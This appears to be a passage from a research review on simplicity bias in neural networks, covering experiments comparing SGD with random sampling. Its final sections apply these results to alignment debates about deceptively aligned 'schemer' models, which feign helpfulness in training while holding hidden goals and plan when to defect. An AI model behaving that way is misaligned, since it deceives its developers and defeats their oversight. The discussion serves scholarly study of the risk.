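A stronger test is to change the prior and check whether the trained functions change with it. Mingard and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper with their ten-layer tanh networks. The prior of these networks is spread almost evenly over levels of complexity at σ_w = 1 and heavily concentrated on complex functions at σ_w = 8. For each target, they trained both kinds of network with advSGD from 1,000 random starting points, using 64 of the 128 inputs, and measured the error on the other 64.

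On simple targets, the σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 networks. Their most common solution was usually simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually found more complex ones. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. No learner could avoid this, because every learner has an average error of 50 per cent on unseen inputs when all possible targets count equally.

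The researchers then predicted the distribution of complexity among the trained functions. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. Grouping functions by complexity K gives

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m,

where the second factor is an average over the five functions of complexity K with the fewest errors. P(K) comes from random networks and the second factor from the target, so nothing in the formula refers to the training algorithm. For three targets and several sizes of training set, the prediction captured the main features of the measured distributions at both weight scales. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five hardly changed it.

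The formula is approximate, partly because it treats the examples as independent draws. It gives a function with 13 wrong outputs about one chance in 950 of fitting 64 examples. If the 64 inputs are all different, as in a subset of the truth table, the true chance is about one in 16,000. The test is also coarser than the hypothesis, because the predicted distribution over complexity could be correct even if the predictions for individual functions were far off. But in a separate test with squared error, where the Gaussian-process posterior has an exact formula, the calculation closely matched the trained networks, even though they were only 40 neurons wide.

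Mingard and colleagues also limited complexity directly by discarding every solution whose LZ complexity exceeded a threshold K_M. They gave 100 training examples to the two kinds of network and to a third learner that picked uniformly among the allowed functions.

- With K_M below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data.
- Errors on unseen inputs were lowest with K_M equal to the target's complexity.
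- As K_M rose further, the uniform learner's error grew in proportion to it, while that of the σ_w = 1 networks barely changed.

In 10,000 samples, the σ_w = 1 networks produced no solution with a complexity much above 70, and the σ_w = 8 networks produced none much below it. The uniform learner has no neurons or gradients, so its success at the best limit shows that restricting a learner to simple functions is enough for it to generalise well on a simple target. Classical generalisation bounds also grow linearly with K_M, because they depend on the logarithm of the number of allowed functions, which is roughly proportional to K_M.

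Fully connected tanh networks trained on images behaved similarly. Their error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 rose with σ_w and with depth. The advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks shrank when the researchers replaced 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones. However, the researchers could not calculate a predicted posterior at this size.

### Larger networks and real data

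*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) is the most extensive comparison of trained networks with the posterior. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs on yes-or-no versions of tasks from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, film reviews and the ionosphere dataset. They defined a network's function as the list of labels it gave to a fixed set of test examples. For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each after its first pass through the data with no training errors, and discarded runs that never achieved this. They estimated the posterior from the Gaussian process for the same architecture.

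The two sets of probabilities correlated closely for SGD and four of its variants. Posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. The researchers concluded that these networks generalise mainly because of the parameter-function map, rather than a special property of SGD.

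The "almost" in the paper's full title refers to smaller differences. Different optimisers gave slightly but measurably different distributions on MNIST. Changing the batch size altered the probabilities under Adam, but changing the learning rate could compensate. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region of an image, raised the probability of the most accurate function in both the posterior and the trained networks. Max-pooling is part of the architecture, so the hypothesis predicts this effect.

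The agreement has been shown only for functions that training finds often enough to count. A million training runs are too few to measure probabilities much below one in a million. If random sampling would find a function with probability 10^−30 and training finds it with probability 10^−9, training favours it by 21 orders of magnitude, but a million runs would almost certainly miss it. The result is still strong evidence for the rough version of the hypothesis, because a training method that ignored the prior would almost always have found functions with negligible posterior probability.

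The choice of functions also limits the comparison. With squared error, it includes only functions that appeared both in training and in samples from the posterior. With cross-entropy, it starts from the functions that training found. The researchers usually then rescaled the estimates to sum to 1, which hides any probability that the posterior gives to functions training never reaches.

SGD may match the Gaussian process without matching random sampling of the finite network itself. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and others found larger differences from SGD when they approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling.

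### The volume hypothesis

A related debate is about accuracy rather than individual functions. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among all weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more of the space than those that generalise badly. SGD would then find them simply because there are more of them. Peleg and Hein tested this in 2024 by drawing random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and found that these networks generalised worse than trained ones. But Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang used far more data in a 2026 study, and their density estimates often peaked at an accuracy similar to or better than that of well-tuned SGD.

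Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, so they tested intermediate amounts by using their Wang-Landau method on image networks with binary weights. The results below are for their basic network, and compare the most common test accuracy among weights that fit the training data with the test accuracy from gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
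|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The density falls steeply on both sides of its peak, so nearly all randomly sampled solutions have an accuracy close to the one shown. The gap usually shrank with more data for the deeper and wider networks too, but there were exceptions. For example, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST between 300 and 600 examples.

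Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Chance accuracy is 10 per cent with ten classes, so on MNIST random sampling achieves 38 per cent of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 examples and 83 per cent with 600. But the ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's, shown in the last column of the table, rose from 1.7 with 30 examples to 2.2 with 600. The ratio also rose on MNIST for the other two architectures, but it fell on Fashion-MNIST for all three.

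Gradient-based training had higher average accuracy in every comparison, so the preference for good solutions doesn't come from volume alone. Noise from small batches probably doesn't explain the advantage, because computing each step from the whole training set gave higher accuracy than using small batches in 16 of the 18 settings. These results show that random sampling can be much less accurate than training in a finite network. They don't directly contradict the 2020 comparison, because the networks had binary weights and were far from infinitely wide.

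Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the target, so the network and the training set alone can't determine whether good solutions fill more space. They regard the larger volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias when the target is simple.

### Initial weights and training dynamics

Changing σ_w changes both the prior and how training proceeds. In the ten-layer tanh networks with σ_w = 8, most neurons start on the flat parts of tanh, and gradients grow rapidly as they propagate back from the output. The networks' poor generalisation might therefore come from the training dynamics rather than the prior.

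*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be in image networks. The researchers trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, multiplying the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, and measured how much average test accuracy varied across these scales. The results below are for batches of 128 images, and the first three rows use the same low learning rate.

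| Training method | Range of test accuracy across initial scales |
|---|---|
| SGD | 26.5 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| Muon, a newer optimiser | 4.0 points |
| SGD with a higher learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 points |

With plain SGD, accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest initial scale to 58.6 per cent at a scale of 2.5, although every setting fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training data. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this range. The tuned version in the last row reached 94.2 per cent at every initial scale.

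The study attributes the range in accuracy to an effect of initialisation that some training methods remove. Different priors over functions are unlikely to explain it, because these networks use batch normalisation, which cancels any overall scaling of the weights in the layer before it. If batch normalisation follows every convolution and the threshold terms start at zero, a random network gives the same labels at every initial scale, so the prior is also the same. The random-sampling hypothesis then predicts that accuracy won't vary with initial scale, but it clearly does under SGD at a low learning rate.

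The size of the training steps may explain the results. When scaling all the weights together doesn't affect the output, doubling them halves the gradient, so each SGD step changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. Between the smallest and largest scales, this relative change falls by a factor of 625 at the start of training. With Adam it falls by a factor of only about 25, because Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. Penalties on large weights shrink them towards a common size, which also fits the results.

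For the Boolean networks, the best evidence against an explanation based purely on training dynamics is that the prior predicted the complexity of trained functions at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 without using any information about training. But at σ_w = 8 the two explanations predict nearly the same result. Outputs on different inputs are almost independent at that setting, so fitting the training examples barely constrains the posterior on unseen inputs, and their labels remain close to random. A network whose weights barely move during training would also keep its near-random initial labels on unseen inputs.

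### Feature learning

The Gaussian-process comparison also excludes feature learning, in which training changes how the hidden layers represent the inputs. In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues describe feature learning in terms of the average product of a layer's outputs on two inputs. Training leaves these averages fixed in an infinitely wide network of the usual kind but changes them in a finite network, where features learned on one task can then help with another. In the 2025 version, they accept that feature learning probably helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They limit their claim to why overparameterised networks generalise at all, and leave open what makes one network better than another.

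Sparse parity is hard to learn with fixed features. With 40 input bits, there are 91,390 possible products of four bits, and the kernel of a wide fully connected network gives them all the same eigenvalue. The prior therefore doesn't distinguish the correct four bits from any other four, and a Gaussian process needs a very large number of examples to identify them. A finite network can increase its weights on the relevant bits during training. *Sometimes less is more* cites work by Barak and others in which the signal from the correct bits builds up gradually while the loss hardly changes, and then accuracy rises abruptly.

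Training can also fit some parts of a function before others, whereas a prior has no such order. According to *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), certain networks tend to learn the terms of a Boolean function's Fourier expansion from low degree to high. This order affects predictions when the training data are incomplete. Suppose one input bit has the same value in every training example. A network that prefers low-degree terms will ignore that bit, so when the bit takes its other value, the network will be wrong wherever the change alters the target. A prior that favours low degrees would lead to similar predictions, so the final function alone can't show whether the preference comes from the prior or from training. The low-to-high rule isn't universal, since the MLP-Mixer architecture seemed to make more errors than the rule predicts.

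The time available for training can matter more than either preference. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren trained transformers on parities for a fixed 10,000 steps and found that more distinct training examples could lower their final accuracy. A wider transformer with 30 times as many examples and twice as many steps did worse than the smaller one. This can't happen with random sampling, because each additional correct example can rule out only wrong functions and so never lowers the posterior probability of the target. Training accuracy also stayed low in these runs, so the transformers had not yet fitted the examples. The effect of extra examples weakened but didn't disappear when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the number of examples.

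## Use of the results in arguments about AI alignment

Training adjusts a model according to its outputs, so two models with the same outputs do equally well in training even if they work differently inside. One model might give helpful answers because helpfulness is its goal. Another might have an unrelated goal and give the same answers because good behaviour now will leave it freer to pursue that goal later. AI alignment researchers describe the second model as deceptively aligned, or as a schemer. If the two behave identically throughout training, the data can't determine which one results, so the outcome depends on what else training favours.

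Two kinds of argument conclude that training would favour schemers:

- Counting arguments start from the premise that many more goals would lead a model to scheme than to be sincerely helpful. Training will therefore probably produce a schemer.
- Simplicity arguments start from the premise that training favours goals that are simpler to represent. A schemer's goal can be almost anything, including something very simple, whereas a helpful model's goal has to match what its developers want, which may be complicated.

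Both arguments depend on how probability is distributed among models that fit the same data. Sampling random networks estimates such a distribution, but the networks are much smaller and the distribution is over Boolean functions rather than goals.

### How the results entered the debate

Mingard summarised the research in two posts for a general audience. The first, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, compares SGD with random sampling. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers, recommended it to alignment researchers. The second, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, is about the prior itself. In one example, 10 million random networks labelled the same 100 handwritten digits as odd or even. The most common labelling had a probability of about 5 per cent, compared with about 10^−30 under a uniform prior.

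Mingard concluded that networks generalise well because P(f) is much larger for simple functions, but he cautioned that the theory gives only an upper bound, which "does not guarantee that the probability really does vary exponentially with complexity".

The fact that each simple function is more probable than each complex one does not mean that typical networks compute simple functions, and typical tanh networks with large weights did not. Similarly, training might usually produce complex goals even if every simple goal were more probable than every complex one, because there are so many more complex goals.

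The word "simple" also caused confusion. The forum post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes a simple function as one that a short program can compute, such as checking whether an image has an even number of black pixels. That function is parity, which randomly sampled wide ReLU networks almost never compute.

### Simplicity and scheming

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considered whether training has high path dependence, where early steps affect later ones and repeated runs can produce very different models, or low path dependence, where every run reaches much the same simple solution. He cited the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low path dependence. If one accepts their result, he said, what training favours is "mostly explained by just a Gaussian prior on the weights". He leaned only slightly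 towards low path dependence, and he thought deception likely in both cases.

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger imagined a model with three parts: knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Any capable model needs similar knowledge and planning, so he compared only the goals:

- An internally aligned model contains a full description of what its developers want.
- A corrigibly aligned model contains a way of finding out what they want.
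- A deceptively aligned model contains any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and works out from its knowledge of training that it should behave well for now.

As the developers' aims become more complicated, the aligned models need longer descriptions but the deceptive model doesn't, so Hubinger concluded that deception eventually becomes the simplest option. A preference for fast models counts against deception, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning every time it runs. He also guessed that models trained only to predict text would not be deceptive, since prediction is a fairly simple objective.

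Joe Carlsmith examines the same arguments in his report *Scheming AIs*. He cites Mingard's work as possible evidence that training favours simple functions, but adds, "I haven't investigated this in any depth." He also warns against using "simple" to mean merely "probable".

Carlsmith suspects that a schemer's advantage in simplicity is very small. Any capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward, so specifying a goal takes only the extra bits needed to point to one of them. If the model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the pointer would use one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

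However, the share of parameters is the wrong measure if the sampling results carry over to goals. In the seven-bit ReLU networks, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the maximum probability of a function. At that rate, a 50-bit difference in complexity would change that maximum by a factor of about 10^15, however large the network. The same rate would apply to any extra machinery that scheming requires. Carlsmith notes that reasoning about when to defect might take additional parameters, and 50 bits of such machinery would cancel a 50-bit advantage.

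Carlsmith also points out the strange prediction that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a strong preference for simplicity would produce a model that pursues hydrogen, even if its training had involved only gold coins. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path that training takes.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, applied the same reasoning to ordinary generalisation. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than succeed, so this reasoning implies that networks will always overfit. In one of their examples, however, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, a task on which networks do generalise. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit those 992 answers, and the share of them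 that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to calculate.

Neural networks can overfit when trained to do so. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for errors on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Many were close in parameter space to networks that generalised well.

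Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Bertrand's paradox, which they mention, is a standard example. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint from the whole disc.

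Random-network experiments avoid this ambiguity because they specify the distribution of the weights. The uneven priors measured in these experiments support Belrose and Pope's central point that counting every function equally gives the wrong answer. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this kind of counting to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance.

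Carlsmith prefers what he calls a hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope answer that this still relies on the principle of indifference, and that an equally persuasive hazy argument would wrongly imply overfitting. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

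### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the essay makes a "subtle but basic mathematical mistake" about simplicity and counting. His side counts programs, or settings of a network's weights, instead of functions. A simple function then makes up a larger share of the count, because the short program that computes it leaves more bits free to take any value.

Suppose that every program has N bits and ignores any bits it doesn't need. If a function needs K bits, then 2^(N−K) programs compute it. With 64 training examples and seven-bit inputs, a lookup table needs 64 bits for the training answers and 64 for the remaining inputs. There are 2^64 tables that fit the data, each with 2^(N−128) programs, for a total of 2^(N−64). A 20-bit rule that fits the same data has 2^(N−20) programs, about 18 trillion times as many as all the lookup tables combined.

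This kind of counting predicts generalisation, so the overfitting objection doesn't refute it. It also counters a second parody in the essay, which claims that a network that overfits is simpler than one that generalises because the overfitting network can return a constant on every new input. But it would still have to store 992 answers of about 14 bits each, which takes far more space than a program for addition.

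It remains uncertain how closely neural networks resemble random programs. Belrose wrote of networks' preference for simple functions, "I would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity". The experimental evidence is mixed. In small ReLU networks, a function's probability fell with its Lempel-Ziv complexity at about the rate that program counting predicts, but parity is an exception. As another explanation, *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions* proposes that layered networks favour functions that can be built from simpler steps in many ways, because each way adds more weight settings that compute the function.

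The debate continued in comments on the essay, and new posts were still linking to it in May 2026. One commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, mentioned GPT-5, which dates the comment to August 2025 or later. He called the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin". He argued that if specifying a goal takes few bits, many goals are available, and that if the specification leaves the goal open, random values will determine it. He limited this argument to an AI that can already plan and deceive. Almost any goal would lead such an AI to behave well in training, so the training data would hardly constrain its goal. He agreed that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

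Another commenter asked what counting adds to the argument once simplicity determines the weights, and described an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network learned to go right instead of collecting the coin, but moving the coin in a few per cent of training episodes fixed this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes, yet the network learned the intended one. This is good evidence against the claim that training can't instil an intended goal because too many alternatives fit the data. It is weaker evidence about schemers, because the network could not reason about its own training.

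### The premises of the inference

To get from random networks to the goals of advanced AI, one needs all of the following premises:

1. Small networks favour simple functions at initialisation.
2. Training roughly samples from that prior, restricted to functions that fit the data.
3. The same holds for large models trained on text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.
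4. Goals can be ranked by the relevant kind of simplicity.
5. The ranking favours a particular kind of goal.

The evidence for these claims gets weaker down the list. Direct counts support the claim about small networks, as long as the weights aren't too large for the activation function and depth. The main support for the claim about training is a comparison by Mingard and colleagues, in which SGD found common functions about as often as random sampling would. But Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent was more accurate than random sampling in finite networks, especially with little data.

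There seems to be no direct test of the random-sampling hypothesis in large language models. The posterior in the small experiments covers only networks that fit every training example, which a text predictor can't do because the same words can have different continuations. Reinforcement learning then starts from a trained model instead of random weights, and the model's own behaviour affects which situations it encounters. Hubinger's evidence on path dependence is mixed. Copies of the language model BERT, trained further on the same data, sometimes generalised in very different ways, but some networks trained on arithmetic eventually found the exact algorithm after a long period of poor performance.

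The experiments rank functions, so ranking goals requires a further step. Researchers can calculate the Lempel-Ziv complexity of a truth table, but they have no agreed way to measure the complexity of a goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that a goal is a separate part of a model. They think training produces many habits that apply in different contexts, and that a goal is a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. Carlsmith also questions whether goals are the only source of differences in complexity between models.

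Another limitation is that, for large inputs, experimenters define a function by its outputs on a fixed set of test examples. A schemer and an aligned model that agreed on those examples would count as the same function, even if they behaved differently elsewhere, so P(f) cannot be used to determine which of them is more probable.

Some argue that a bias towards simple functions favours scheming because a schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest to represent. Others reply that an aligned model can act on its goal directly, without reasoning about training and when to defect. The sampling results don't measure how complex a goal is to represent or how much computation this reasoning takes, so they don't show whether an aligned or a misaligned goal is simpler.

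Belrose and Pope argue that known biases of neural networks are evidence against scheming. They describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to implement. Writing out intermediate steps may ease this limit, as it does for transformers computing parity. They also note that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But sensitivity is an average over inputs, so a function whose output changes sharply on only a few inputs can still have low sensitivity. For example, a seven-bit function that returns 1 on a single input has a sensitivity of 1/64, compared with 1/7 for a function that copies one bit.

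For a perceptron, the chance of a hidden exception can be calculated exactly. Suppose a seven-input perceptron with independent normal weights and no threshold term has been tested on every input except 0000001 and returned 0 each time. The constant 0 function fits these results and has a prior probability of 1/128. The function that returns 1 only on 0000001 also fits and has a prior probability of 1/896. The chance of a hidden exception is therefore 1/8, compared with 1/2 if both functions had the same prior probability. If the untested input is 0000011 instead, the chance is zero, because this perceptron can't return 1 on that input alone.
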